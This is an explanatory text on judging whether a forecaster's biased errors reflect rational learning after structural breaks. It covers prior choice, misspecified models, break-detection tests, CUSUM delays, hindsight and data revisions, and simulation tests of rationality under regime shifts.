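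When the prior starts below the truth, the average estimates of both ρ and γ are still far too low after almost 70 years. This is partly because raising either parameter makes the rate more persistent, so the learner can't easily tell which one it has underestimated. When Farmer and colleagues removed the permanent shocks and told the learner so, it learned ρ much faster but still took decades.

The 70-year result, however, depends on an extreme prior. In that simulation, the prior for ρ has a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.10, so the true value is 5.5 standard deviations away. A learner whose prior gave the true value more weight would have made better progress. The prior fitted to the real data is less extreme, since the learner's 2019 estimate of about 0.9 is only about two standard deviations above its starting estimate.

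Learning is fast when a series returns quickly to its average and the size of its fluctuations stays constant, because each observation then provides a lot of information about the parameters. It is also fast when a pattern repeats often, as daily and yearly weather cycles do. Farmer and colleagues cite a consistent finding by Mankiw and Miron (1986). Before the Federal Reserve was founded, when interest rates had a strong seasonal pattern, bond yields came closer to what accurate forecasts of short-term rates would imply.

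Even the interest-rate learner estimates the current values of μ and x accurately reasonably quickly. The inflation model in the first example would need only a few quarters to learn that inflation is now about 5%, but it could take decades to learn how long such shifts usually last. An auditor should therefore tolerate errors about the current level for much less time than repeated predictions of a return to normal. If the parameters themselves sometimes break, as Farmer and colleagues think they have, learning about them could continue for centuries.

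### Priors chosen to fit the errors

If rational learning can explain errors for that long, much depends on the prior. The obvious objection is that Farmer and colleagues chose the prior to fit the errors. They searched for the one whose forecasts best reproduced the failed tests, adjusting four numbers (the centre and spread of the priors for ρ and γ) to match 15 coefficients from the survey tests and 14 from tests on bond yields. Having only four numbers to adjust makes 29 coefficients harder to match, but coefficients at neighbouring horizons move together, so the 29 amount to far fewer separate facts.

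They answer the objection partly by trying other priors. One is nearly flat for γ and very wide for ρ. Another starts the learner in 1951 with roughly the beliefs the original learner had reached by 2019.

| | Average error, 1 quarter | Average error, 4 quarters | Autocorrelation, 1 quarter | Coibion-Gorodnichenko β, 3 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | −0.18 | −0.70 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| Fitted prior | −0.15 | −0.51 | 0.36 | 0.89 |
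| Very wide prior | −0.10 | −0.35 | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| Beliefs of 2019 | −0.13 | −0.43 | 0.33 | 0.74 |

The choice of prior matters a good deal for the average error and for bond yields. The very wide prior explains only half of the survey's bias at four quarters and makes the match with bond yields much worse, but it leaves autocorrelation and under-reaction almost unchanged.

The evidence on accuracy is the best part of the defence. Averaged over horizons, the very wide prior gave almost exactly the same root-mean-squared error as the fitted one. A defect has to make predictions worse, and on this evidence a forecaster in 1951 would have gained nothing overall by using the wider prior. Both learners beat the survey by about 3%, but the comparison was unfair because Farmer and colleagues gave them the whole quarter's interest rates, while survey respondents have to answer around the middle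 of the quarter.

The last row of the table fits the explanation poorly. A learner with the beliefs of 2019 should have started much closer to the truth, and in the simulation a prior centred on the truth brought autocorrelation down to 0.01. Yet this learner's errors are about as autocorrelated as the others'. Even the beliefs of 2019 may have been far from the truth, but the model itself could also be a cause. Under the two-part model, successive changes in the rate can never be positively correlated, whatever the values of ρ and γ. The real series consists of quarterly averages, and averaging alone gives successive changes in a random walk a correlation of about 0.25. The learner can't discover this feature of the data because its model excludes it. Farmer and colleagues ran their simulation to address the concern that the model is misspecified. It shows that slow learning can produce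 these errors even when the model is correct, but it can't show that the model was right for the real data.

Farmer and colleagues' other argument for their prior is historical. From 1727 until 1951, the yield on British perpetual government bonds never rose above 6%, even during the Napoleonic Wars, and the United States had been on a gold or silver standard for most of its history. A forecaster in 1951 therefore had good reason to doubt that interest rates would rise for thirty years. But Farmer and colleagues also exclude data from before 1951 from the learner's sample because they say monetary policy was fundamentally different then. If the old regime was too different to learn from, it is also a weaker basis for a prior. The history makes low persistence a reasonable guess, but it doesn't justify a prior with a mean of 0.76 and a standard deviation of 0.07.

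A prior is easier to defend if someone can derive it without looking at the errors it is supposed to explain. An auditor could estimate ρ and γ from short-term interest rates before 1951, in several countries, and fix the prior before running the learner. The auditor could also fit the prior to one set of facts and test it on another. Farmer and colleagues come close to this in a variant where beliefs about γ reset in 1990, by which time the Federal Reserve had spent a decade promising low inflation. They chose the priors to match the test coefficients, and the learner then also reproduced most of the movement in the gap between ten-year and three-month rates. For a company's own model, a dated design document in which the builders explained how long they expected shocks to last, and why, would be better still, if one exists.

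The benchmark learner should also have access to the information that real forecasters used. In *How Do We Learn About the Long Run?*, Crump, Eusepi and colleagues (2025) studied individual forecasts of 16 US economic variables from 1998 to 2016, some reaching eleven years ahead. Forecasters revised their long-run forecasts often, and in step with their short-run ones, as a learner separating permanent from temporary changes would. But for most variables the long-run revisions also followed news about output, inflation, unemployment and interest rates. Crump and colleagues conclude that models in which people forecast each variable from its own past, as the learner of Farmer and colleagues does, are misspecified. With more series to learn from, a rational learner might have recognised the long fall in interest rates sooner, and some of the 0.51 points now attributed to slow learning would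 then need another explanation.

### When the truth is not among the options

More data will eventually correct even these slow learners if their model includes the truth. Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it, so it can raise any probability except zero, and a learner that gave the break no chance would never come to believe in it. In the example of a shift from 0 to 1, a learner that gave the break a one-in-a-million chance would consider it as likely as not after about 28 typical observations.

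A learner with a misspecified model still ends up somewhere. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, worked out where: its beliefs concentrate on whichever of the available explanations come closest to the truth. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

divergence = average of log [P(outcome, true process) / P(outcome, candidate)]

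where the average is over outcomes from the true process. It is zero only for the true process itself. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ, it equals the squared difference between their means divided by 2σ². Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved a similar result for models too flexible to describe with a fixed number of parameters, and showed what determines the speed of convergence.

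Suppose the two-process learner considers only means of 0 and 1, but the break moved the mean to 0.7. The divergence is 0.245 for the old process and 0.045 for the new one, so the learner becomes ever more certain of a mean of 1. Its forecasts start about 0.65 too low. On the average path they reach 0.7 after about nineteen observations, and an auditor who checked then would think the learner had finished learning. The forecasts then keep rising toward 1, so their error approaches 0.3 and never goes away.

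If the true mean is exactly 0.5, both candidates are equally close to it. The log-odds then don't drift in either direction, and the forecast keeps swinging between values near 0 and values near 1. Berk showed more generally that when several explanations tie for closest, beliefs may never settle on any of them, however much data arrives.

Leaving out breaks is the misspecification that matters most here. *Mislearning of Factor Risk Premia under Structural Breaks* (Qiu, 2026) models investors who estimate the extra return on certain groups of shares, such as those of small companies. The true extra return drifts and occasionally jumps. The investors use a Kalman filter that allows for no jumps and too little drift, so their gain is too small and their estimates stay biased long after each jump.

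The gain formula for gradual drift shows how large the effect can be. If the right gain is 0.2, as in the earlier example, the bias from a jump halves in about three observations. An investor who believes that the variance of the steps is 1/2,000 of the variance of the noise, when the true ratio is 1/20, uses a gain of about 0.022 and needs 31 observations to halve the same bias. Each error fades, but the investor never catches up if jumps come more often than every few dozen observations.

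### Measuring the cost of ignoring breaks

Qiu measures "mislearning" by comparing how much probability two models gave to each month's return before it happened:

Δ(t) = log [p(return, model with breaks) / p(return, stable model)]

A positive Δ means that the model with breaks predicted the month's return better. Suppose the stable model assumes returns have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the model with breaks adds a 5% chance that the standard deviation is 3. A return of 0 gives a Δ of −0.03, while a return of 4 gives about 3.1. A single large Δ may therefore reflect just one unusual month. Qiu also uses a rolling average, which is a better guide to lasting change.

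In Qiu's data on six groups of US stock returns, the model with breaks classified 47% of months as break months for the overall market, and Δ in those months averaged slightly below zero. For a strategy of buying profitable companies and selling unprofitable ones, only 10% of months were break months, but Δ in them averaged 1.2. Since the market was in a "break" state nearly half the time, it was probably moving between calm and turbulent periods, so not all of its break months were lasting structural breaks.

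High values of Δ preceded higher returns over the next twelve months in those six groups, once Qiu controlled for other measures of risk. The relation was not reliable at three or six months, and Δ did not predict risk-adjusted returns over twelve months in a wider set of 212 portfolios. Even a strong relation would not have shown that investors ignore breaks, because Qiu assumes that they do. An auditor can avoid such an assumption if the audited model published probabilities or ranges. The auditor can use those in place of the stable model and measure how much worse they were than those of a rival model that allowed for breaks.

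Whether a learner like this is defective depends on whether its narrow model was defensible. Every model leaves something out, and a simple one can forecast as well as a flexible one that has more parameters to estimate. Qiu notes that learning how often jumps occur takes much longer than tracking the thing that jumps, but does not claim that investors could never change their model. This defence weakens as evidence against the model builds up, as measured by the sum of Δ over time. Suppose a forecaster initially had reason to put the odds at 99 to 1 against a model with breaks. The two models become equally likely once the sum reaches 4.6, which takes a little over two years if Δ averages 0.5 a quarter and more than eleven years if it averages 0.1.

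That calculation roughly limits how long the excuse can hold. The limit applies only if the forecaster could have built the rival model from the data it had at the time. If it could, and the people running it kept the old model long after the sum had passed any threshold they could justify, the fault lies in the system around the model, even if the model applied Bayes' rule perfectly.

### Two explanations for the same forecasts

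Brav and Heaton (2002), in *Competing Theories of Financial Anomalies*, compare two kinds of explanation for odd patterns in asset prices. Behavioural theories attribute the patterns to investors who handle information badly, while theories of "rational structural uncertainty" attribute them to investors who handle information well but don't know how the economy works. Although the two kinds of theory drop opposite assumptions, Brav and Heaton find their mathematics and predictions so similar that they are difficult to tell apart.

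In the simplest case, a rational learner and a miscalibrated forecaster make identical predictions. The inflation model moved its forecast a fifth of the way toward each outcome. That could be the right response to good evidence that the level drifts, or it could give recent outcomes too much weight. A longer record won't help the auditor unless something in it makes the two kinds of forecaster predict differently.

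A long calm period could help distinguish rational learning from miscalibration. A rational forecaster that is also learning how much the level drifts should gradually lower its gain during such a period, while one that always overweights recent data would not. But the amount of drift is about as hard to learn as the persistence of interest rates, so a gain that hasn't fallen after a few quiet years is only weak evidence of a defect.

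## Finding and dating the break

Learning can excuse a forecaster's biased predictions only after the process has changed, and only for as long as a good learner would have needed to adjust. To check this excuse, an auditor has to find out whether there was a break, when it happened, and how soon anyone could have noticed. Most break tests use only the outcomes, not the forecasts, so they can show how long the excuse might apply but not whether this forecaster was learning as fast as a good learner would.

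### Testing for one break

The economist Gregory Chow published the oldest of the standard tests in 1960. It needs a suspected break date and a regression model of the outcomes. The auditor fits the model to all the data, then separately to the data before and after the date. If nothing changed, splitting the data should barely improve the fit. The test statistic measures the improvement:

F = [(S − S1 − S2) / k] / [(S1 + S2) / (T − 2k)]

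S is the sum of squared residuals from the single fit, S1 and S2 are the sums from the two separate fits, k is the number of coefficients, and T is the number of observations.

In the invented inflation case, the simplest model has one coefficient, the average. Suppose the eight quarters near 5% followed 40 quarters in which inflation averaged 2% with a standard deviation of one point. Fitting a separate average on each side of the break cuts the sum of squared residuals from about 99 to 39. This gives an F of about 70, and anything above about 4 is significant at the 5% level. The test assumes equal noise on both sides of the break. The new readings vary much less than the old ones, but the jump is too large for that to matter.

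The threshold of 4 is valid only if the auditor chose the date without looking at the data. Someone who picks the biggest jump on a chart and then tests it will often find a "significant" break in pure noise. A date from outside the data can mislead too. For example, economists have tested whether the Federal Reserve's policy changed when its chairman did. Boldea and Hall (2025) warn in *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* that a significant result may reflect a change at some other date.

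In *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (1993), Donald Andrews showed how to test for a break when its date is unknown. His test computes a Chow-type statistic for every date in the middle of the sample, usually the middle 70%, and keeps the largest. The largest of many statistics tends to be high even without a break, so the large-sample 5% threshold for one coefficient is 8.85, compared with 3.84 when the date is known in advance.

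Leaving out the ends of the sample is awkward for an auditor, who usually cares about a recent break. In the inflation example, 15% of 48 quarters is a little over seven, so the test cannot date the break correctly until the eighth quarter after it. The test may reject stability before then, but it will date the break too early.

Searching for breaks closer to the end of the data makes the test unreliable. Van Norden (2010), in *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth*, simulated 652 months of data with no break. A test that should have given a false alarm 5% of the time did so 5.9% of the time when it left out 15% of the data at each end, and 8.6% when it left out 5%. With 120 months, the rate was about 9% even when it left out 20%. Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, searched to within 5% of the end of the data in a well-known test and found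 a break in US manufacturing productivity, with a p-value of 0.16%. Correcting for this problem with Van Norden's simulations raises the p-value to 0.97%, which is still strong evidence of a break.

With some versions of the test, the chance of detecting a break can fall toward zero as the break gets larger if the noise is autocorrelated, as Casini and Perron (2018) describe in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*. These versions estimate the noise as if there had been no break, so a large break inflates the estimate, which makes the break harder to detect. Estimating the noise separately on each side of the break avoids this, but Boldea and Hall advise against it because it produces too many false alarms in small samples. An auditor who suspects a large break should try both methods.

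### Several breaks and uncertain dates

A long record may contain several breaks, and Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron devised the usual method for finding them. For a given number of breaks, it chooses the dates that minimize the sum of squared residuals. With 100 observations, there are about 72 million ways to place five breaks but only 5,050 possible unbroken stretches of data, so the method computes the fit of each stretch once and then finds the best combination.

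To decide how many breaks there are, the auditor first tests no breaks against at least one. If that test rejects the no-break hypothesis, the auditor tests one break against two, and so on, usually up to five. Each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm, so Boldea and Hall suggest a 1% significance level for each, which keeps the overall false alarm rate at 5% or less.

The standard thresholds also assume that the variance of the data stays the same when the coefficients do. Most macroeconomic series became calmer after 1984, so Boldea and Hall recommend computing thresholds by simulation instead:

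1. Fit the model to the whole sample without breaks.
2. Multiply each residual by a random number with mean zero and variance one, such as a random plus or minus sign.
3. Add the results back to the fitted values to make an artificial series that has no break but has the same pattern of calm and noisy periods.
4. Compute the test statistic, and repeat some 400 or 1,000 times to see how large it gets by chance.

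Casini and Perron report that when a break is small, the usual confidence intervals for its date contain the true date less often than they should. The most accurate alternative gives wider intervals, which can cover the entire sample even when the break is large. If the interval runs from early 2020 to late 2021, a forecaster that adjusted in early 2022 may have taken two years or only a few months. An auditor should assess the forecaster using both ends of the interval. If the conclusions differ, the estimated date can't show whether the forecaster was learning rationally or was miscalibrated.

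### Breaks in the forecaster's performance

A break in the outcomes need not harm a forecaster for long if it adapts. A forecaster can also get worse without any change in the relationships it relies on, because the noise has grown. Giacomini and Rossi (2005), in *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns*, therefore test the performance itself. They define a surprise loss for each forecast:

surprise loss = loss on the new forecast − average loss in the data used to fit the model

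The loss is usually the squared error. If performance has held up, surprise losses should average about zero. The test statistic is

t = √n × (average surprise loss) / σ

where n is the number of forecasts and σ is an estimate of the variability of the surprise losses that allows for autocorrelation. A value above 1.64 signals a breakdown at the 5% level.

In the inflation example, the model that moves a fifth of the way toward each outcome would have an average squared error of about 1.1 before the break and 3.1 over the eight quarters after it, a surprise loss of 2.0. Over the last four of those quarters, its surprise loss would be −0.2. A frozen model that kept forecasting 2% would have a surprise loss of 8 throughout. Eight quarters are too few for the formal test, which was reliable in Giacomini and Rossi's simulations with samples of 100 or more, but the averages clearly distinguish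 the two models.

Squared error reflects both bias and noise, so it can return to normal while bias remains. In the last four quarters, the adjusting model's surprise loss is back to normal, but its forecasts are still too low by 0.9 points on average. Inflation became steadier after the break, and the drop in noise offset the remaining bias in the loss. If noise increases instead, the test can report a breakdown even when the forecasts are unbiased and can't be improved. Giacomini and Rossi therefore warn that a breakdown alone doesn't mean the model should be changed, unless the model also gives ranges or probabilities, which the extra noise makes wrong. To test for bias, an auditor can use the error itself as the loss rather than its square, which makes the procedure a test of the mean error.

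The forecast-breakdown test has an advantage over Chow's test when a model's inputs change. Giacomini and Rossi simulated a stable relationship between inflation and unemployment, using the actual history of US unemployment as the input. A standard break test wrongly indicated instability in every simulation because the behavior of unemployment had changed over time. The forecast-breakdown test gave about the expected number of false alarms, but it was worse than the standard test at detecting a single lasting change in the mean.

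Overfitting is an easier fault to correct. A model fits the data used to estimate it better than new data, even without a break. With k coefficients and m observations, this adds about 2k/m times the noise variance to the surprise loss, on average. The auditor should subtract this amount, which is 40% of the noise variance for ten coefficients and 50 observations.

If the baseline period for comparing errors moves forward each time a model is retrained, it soon includes the months of large errors after the break, and later errors no longer look surprising. *Testing for a Forecast Accuracy Breakdown under Long Memory* (2024) recommends a fixed baseline for this reason. An auditor who suspects a single break should use a fixed baseline period that ends before it.

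Giacomini and Rossi applied their test to forecasts of US inflation based on unemployment. Using data as first published, they found strong evidence of a breakdown at the one-year horizon after 1993. With revised data over a longer period, they found the evidence at the one-month horizon instead.

### Breaks too small to model

Even a real break may not be worth acting on. Suppose a forecaster predicts with an average of past data, and the level shifted by d partway through. Averaging all the data leaves a bias, because some of the data is old. Using only the new data removes the bias but makes the average noisier. With noise of standard deviation σ and a known break date, dropping the old data pays only if

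(d/σ)² > 1/(number of old observations) + 1/(number of new observations)

With 90 old observations and 30 new ones, accounting for the shift improves forecasts only if the shift exceeds 0.21 standard deviations. At exactly that size, ignoring it works equally well, because the resulting bias of 0.16 standard deviations is offset by steadier forecasts. A bias that small is therefore not a sign of a defect.

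*Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?* (Boot and Pick, 2019) extends this reasoning to unknown dates. Estimating the date makes the forecast from new data worse, so the break has to be bigger before that forecast beats one from all the data. In the example with 90 and 30 observations, the threshold rises to about 0.3 standard deviations. If the break comes after only 18 of the 120 observations, the threshold is about 0.76, partly because there are so few old observations to distort the average.

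Boot and Pick based a test on the threshold and ran it on 130 monthly US economic series, using ten years of data at a time for forecasts from 1970 to 2015.

| Forecasting model | Samples with a break, Andrews's test | Samples with a break worth modelling | Reduction in mean squared error from acting only on the breaks worth modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the latest value | 21.9% | 10.2% | 5.2% |
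| Uses the latest six values | 11.4% | 3.7% | 7.1% |

The last column compares how well the two tests indicate when to drop old data, in samples where at least one test found a break. Around half to two thirds of the breaks that Andrews's test detected were not worth modelling. Some labour-market and consumption series had breaks worth modelling in up to 70% of samples, while price and stock-market series had hardly any.

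A significant break test therefore doesn't show that the forecaster should have changed its model. But the result depends on squared error and on short samples. As new data accumulate, the right-hand side of the inequality shrinks, and a shift that was rightly ignored at first can become worth modelling. A lender that loses money from even a small bias in one direction may also have reason to act sooner.

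### Detection delay as a yardstick

A forecaster at work has to judge each new observation as it arrives. The standard tool for this is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. It keeps a running score of the evidence for a change and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. For a shift in the mean from 0 to 1, with noise of standard deviation 1, the rule is

new score = the larger of 0 and (old score + x − 0.5)

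The two-process learner added the same x − 0.5 to its log-odds. Before a shift this term averages −0.5, so the score stays near zero, and afterwards the score climbs. When the alarm sounds, the last time the score was at zero is a natural estimate of the break date. (Economists also use the name CUSUM for a test from 1975 that adds up a regression's residuals over a completed sample. Van Norden notes that Andrews's test is generally better at detecting breaks than that one.)

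Raising the threshold gives fewer false alarms but slower detection. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) reviews the main result about this trade-off, which is that CUSUM has the shortest worst-case average delay of all detectors with a given rate of false alarms. The worst case is when the data before the break are those that slow detection the most. An auditor can therefore use CUSUM's delay to judge how fast detection could have been.

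If false alarms come once in γ periods on average, then for large γ the shortest possible average delay is approximately

delay = ln(γ) / I

as *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) sets out. I is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new process and the old, which is 0.5 for a shift of one standard deviation and 0.125 for a shift half as large. With one false alarm per 1,000 periods, the delays are ln(1000)/0.5, or about 14 periods, and ln(1000)/0.125, or about 55. The formula is exact only in the limit of very rare false alarms, and at realistic rates it is too high. A more precise approximation by the statistician David Siegmund gives the last column below.

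| Shift, in standard deviations | Periods per false alarm | Delay from the simple formula | More precise delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 14 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 55 | 31 |
| 1 | 100 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 37 | 15 |

The ten periods in the first row are close to the twelve that the Bayesian changepoint learner needed to favour a break when its prior rate was one break per thousand observations.

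Errors are weak evidence of a defect if they occur before the best feasible detector would have detected the break. In the inflation example, a CUSUM designed for a shift of one point, with one false alarm per 1,000 quarters, has a threshold of about 5.1. Its score reaches 2.6 after the first quarter, 4.9 after the second and 7.6 after the third, which triggers the alarm. The adjusting model makes three fifths of its total error in those three quarters. Its next five errors average 1.0 point and need another explanation, such as a well-founded belief that surprises usually fade. The frozen model's errors stay around 3 points in the five quarters after the alarm, when the people responsible for it could have acted.

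The auditor should set the false-alarm rate before looking at the errors, since the choice of rate can change the verdict. One false alarm per 1,000 periods may suit a model that runs daily, but with quarterly data it means one in 250 years. A forecaster willing to accept one every 25 years should notice a shift of one standard deviation in about six quarters instead of ten. These delays are averages, and with the stricter rate, detecting the same shift takes more than 20 quarters in somewhat fewer than one case in ten.

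Most forecasters can't be expected to detect a break as quickly as CUSUM, which needs to know both the old distribution and the new one. *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (2025) describes the usual substitute, which estimates the unknown distributions from the data and scores the best-fitting change. A detector that has to learn the size of the shift will generally take longer than one that already knows it. The delays in the table also assume independent observations. Inflation tends to stay high or low for several quarters at a time, which would cause more false alarms, and raising the threshold to prevent them would lengthen the delay.

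In another way the yardstick is too lenient, because a forecaster can adjust before an alarm. The filter with a gain of 0.2 removes almost nine tenths of the bias from a shift within ten observations without detecting a break. The detection delay can justify keeping the old model, but not ignoring ten surprises in a series that the forecaster had reason to think was drifting.

### The hindsight problem

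An auditor who arrives years later has data that the forecaster lacked. If the level shifts by one standard deviation after 100 observations, the Chow statistic for the true break date, ignoring noise, is about 5 after five more observations, 9 after ten and 33 after fifty. A chart of the full series therefore makes the break look obvious from its first day, when the forecaster had little evidence of it.

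American productivity in the 1990s shows how long a break can go unrecognized. Economists now generally date the acceleration to the middle of the decade, but van Norden's review of what they wrote at the time shows that they took years to see it. In 1998 Robert Gordon was still remarking that productivity growth had failed to pick up. Alan Blinder and Janet Yellen later recalled that the rise looked cyclical in standard tests that year. Professional estimates of long-run growth changed little until 1999 and then jumped in 2000. A model that still forecast slow productivity growth in 1998 was in line with those estimates, and dating the break to 1995 does not make its errors a defect.

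Van Norden also measured how long detection should take, using simulations based on Canadian productivity, which grew by 1.4% a year. He used a later end-of-sample test by Andrews, which compares the most recent residuals with those from every earlier stretch of the same length. It doesn't need many observations after the break, but a rise in noise can also produce a positive result. If growth doubled, the test had an even chance of detecting the change after about six quarters. If growth rose by half, to 2.1%, it took about five years to reach the same chance. These figures assume that the tester knew which date to test, so a forecaster would probably have needed longer.

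Statistical offices add to the problem by revising their figures. Canadian data available at the time showed strong evidence of a break in early 1999, until a revision of GDP in May 2002 removed it. For parts of the 1990s, revised data showed breaks that the original figures had not. An auditor who uses today's figures may therefore blame a forecaster for missing a signal that was not in the data at the time.

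An auditor needs to know both when the process changed and when the evidence of the change became strong enough to act on. A full-sample test, which uses data from the whole period, gives the best estimate of the first date. A real-time test, which uses only the data available at each date, before later revisions, gives the second. The second date is the one that matters for judging errors. Repeating the real-time test every quarter requires a stricter threshold to keep false alarms rare.

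Even a break detected in real time may later look less certain. James Kahn and Robert Rich's model estimates the probability that American productivity is in a low-growth regime. In September 2006, its estimate for the first quarter of that year was well under 10%. The estimate for that same quarter was well over 95% by December 2008, but below 60% by March 2010. A forecaster that switched to low growth in 2008 on this evidence might appear in 2010 to have overreacted, although it had followed the best estimate available at the time.

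## Comparing forecast errors with those of a simulated rational forecaster

An auditor can date a break to learn when a forecaster had reason to be wrong, but the date doesn't show how large a good forecaster's errors would have been. The four standard checks don't show this either, because when regimes change, even a forecaster that understands the economy perfectly can fail them for decades. A fairer test is to compare the forecaster's errors with those of a rational forecaster simulated in an economy that changes regime.

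Hajdini and Kurmann (2024), in *Predictable Forecast Errors in Full-Information Rational Expectations Models with Regime Shifts*, use a small example to show what goes wrong. A variable y responds to a driving force x, strongly in one regime and weakly in the other:

y(t) = a × x(t), where a is 2 in regime 1 and 0.5 in regime 2

x(t) = 0.9 × x(t−1) + shock

Each regime has a 70% chance of continuing into the next period. The forecaster knows all this, including which regime is running now, so it has nothing to learn. It doesn't know which regime comes next, so it averages over both:

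forecast = 0.9 × x × [P(regime 1 next) × 2 + P(regime 2 next) × 0.5]

Suppose regime 1 is in effect and x is 1. The forecast is 0.9 × (0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 0.5), or 1.395. If regime 1 continues, y will average 1.8 and the forecast will be 0.405 too low. If regime 2 takes over, y will average 0.45 and the forecast will be 0.945 too high. Weighted by their probabilities, the two errors cancel, but an auditor who examines a single past period sees only one of them.

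| Regime now | Regime next | Average error when x = 1 | Error per unit of current y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.405 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 2 | −0.945 | −0.47 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.945 | 1.89 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.405 | −0.81 |

The forecaster uses the same method throughout, but it seems to have under-reacted to current conditions whenever regime 1 comes next, because the error then has the same sign as current y, and to have over-reacted whenever regime 2 comes next.

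The peso problem works the same way, with traders allowing for a devaluation that doesn't come. Hajdini and Kurmann add that the kind of regime change matters. If only the average level of a series shifts, then for a given sequence of regimes the forecasts are biased, but current conditions don't help predict the errors beyond that bias. If only the size of the shocks changes, a fully informed forecaster's errors are neither biased nor predictable, so higher volatility alone can't explain one-sided errors from such a forecaster.

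### Waves of over- and under-reaction

A regression over many periods mixes the four cases in the table, in proportions that depend on which regimes happened to occur. If each regime continued in exactly 70% of periods, the slope of the errors on current y would average zero, apart from a small bias in short samples. Hajdini and Kurmann's formula gives an average slope of about 0.06 if regime 1 continued 80% of the time, and about −0.06 if it continued 60% of the time. In a 40-quarter record with 20 quarters in regime 1, the share of those 20 quarters after which the regime continues has a standard deviation of about ten percentage points, so deviations of this size are common.

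In the simulations with regime changes, slopes estimated over rolling 40-quarter windows swung widely and were often statistically significant, whereas they were almost never significant without regime changes. Slopes estimated from the Survey of Professional Forecasters vary in a similar way. Inflation forecasters appeared to over-react to current inflation and under-react to news in the 1970s, and again from the 1990s to the mid-2000s. Both patterns were weaker in between and afterwards. A fixed tendency to over- or under-react can't by itself explain these changes over time.

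The waves cancel out in a long enough record, but Hajdini and Kurmann conclude that the 100 to 200 quarters usually available are unlikely to be enough. In their simulations, slopes were still about ten times as far from zero, on average, as they would have been without regime changes. Regimes in those simulations lasted only 3.3 quarters on average. When Hajdini and Kurmann fitted the same kind of model to US output growth, each regime had a 98% chance of continuing each quarter, so it lasted 50 quarters on average. Two hundred quarters would contain about four regime changes, far too few for their frequency to match what a rational forecaster expected.

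### How often rational forecasters fail

Andolfatto, Hendry and Moran (2005), in *Are Inflation Expectations Rational?*, measured how often the Mincer-Zarnowitz test, a standard test of forecast rationality, rejects forecasters who are rational by construction. They simulated an economy whose central bank changes its inflation target about once every ten years, typically by several percentage points. In one version people know the target, while in the other they see interest rates move but can't tell a new target from a temporary deviation, so they estimate the target with a Kalman filter. They generated 1,000 histories of 80 quarters for each version and ran the test on the inflation forecasts, at a level that should reject rational forecasts 5% of the time.

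| | Forecasts one quarter ahead | Forecasts four quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Target known | 12.5% rejected | 34.0% rejected |
| Target hidden | 17.1% rejected | 38.1% rejected |

These rates make a failed test much weaker evidence that a forecaster is defective. Suppose a defective forecaster would always fail. If rational forecasters failed 5% of the time, a defective forecaster would be 20 times as likely to fail as a rational one. With a 38.1% failure rate for rational forecasters, it would be only 2.6 times as likely.

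Learning accounts for little of this. Hiding the target added four or five percentage points, and the rest came mainly from short samples of slow-moving data. When Andolfatto and colleagues removed monetary shocks, the test still rejected 41.2% of four-quarter forecasts in samples of 80 quarters, and 15.2% in samples of 500. When they made the remaining technology shocks fade faster, the 80-quarter rate fell to about 17%. An auditor can therefore expect many false alarms with a slow-moving series, even if it never had a break.

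In real surveys, test results can depend heavily on the period chosen. Andolfatto and colleagues cite a test of inflation forecasts in the Livingston Survey, a long-running US poll of economists. The test rejected unbiasedness from 1960 to mid-1980 and again from mid-1980 to 1997, but not over the two periods combined (p = 0.32). Forecasts tended to be too low while inflation rose and too high while it fell, so the errors offset each other over the combined period.

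When many forecasters fail a test of unbiasedness over the same period, their failures are closer to one piece of evidence than to dozens, because a history that makes one rational forecaster fail will make most of the others fail too. According to *Knightian Uncertainty Dispatch* (2026), a newsletter on forecasting under structural change, Victor Zarnowitz found in 1984 that roughly 70% of individual inflation forecasters in one survey failed such a test. Those forecasters all lived through the same inflation, so chance could still explain why so many failed.

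### The simulation test

Hajdini and Kurmann replace the comparison with zero by a comparison with simulated rational forecasters. Their test works as follows:

1. Choose a model of the outcomes that allows for regime changes, and estimate it. Keep the whole range of plausible parameter values, with their probabilities, as well as the best estimate.
2. Draw one set of parameters from that range.
3. Draw a path of regimes, using the probability that the estimated model gives to each regime at each date in the real sample.
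4. Generate artificial outcomes along that path, together with the forecasts that a fully informed rational forecaster would have made at each date.
5. Run the regression under test on the artificial data and record its slope.
6. Repeat many times, and find where the slope from the real forecasts falls in the resulting distribution.

The p-value is the share of simulated slopes at least as far from the centre of the distribution as the real one. Because the artificial samples are as short as the real one, the distribution includes the distortions that small samples cause. The third step keeps the simulated regimes close to those that probably occurred, so forecasts from the 1970s are compared with simulations that include similar regimes.

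Hajdini and Kurmann first applied the test with the two-regime model to forecasts of US output growth four quarters ahead, for 1970–2019. The slope of the errors on current growth is −0.105, which suggests mild over-reaction. An ordinary test gives a p-value of 0.11, which is only weak evidence against rational forecasting, and the simulation test gives 0.45. The simulation p-value is higher because the simulated slopes centre below zero and are more spread out than ordinary standard errors imply.

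The slope from regressing the survey forecasters' errors on their forecast revisions is 0.717, with a p-value close to zero in both tests. In this model, a rational forecaster with full information would almost never appear to under-react to news as much as the survey forecasters did.

Hajdini and Kurmann then used a much larger model, with households, firms and a central bank that switches between responding strongly and weakly to inflation. They estimated it on seven US series, drew 1,000 sets of parameters and simulated 200 samples for each set. The table compares the resulting p-values with those from ordinary tests.

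| Errors regressed on | Ordinary, 1970–2019 | Simulation, 1970–2019 | Ordinary, 1983–2019 | Simulation, 1983–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current output growth | 0.107 | 0.359 | 0.594 | 0.778 |
| Current inflation | 0.480 | 0.404 | 0.017 | 0.290 |
| Revisions to output growth forecasts | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.092 | below 0.001 |
| Revisions to inflation forecasts | 0.029 | below 0.001 | 0.617 | 0.278 |

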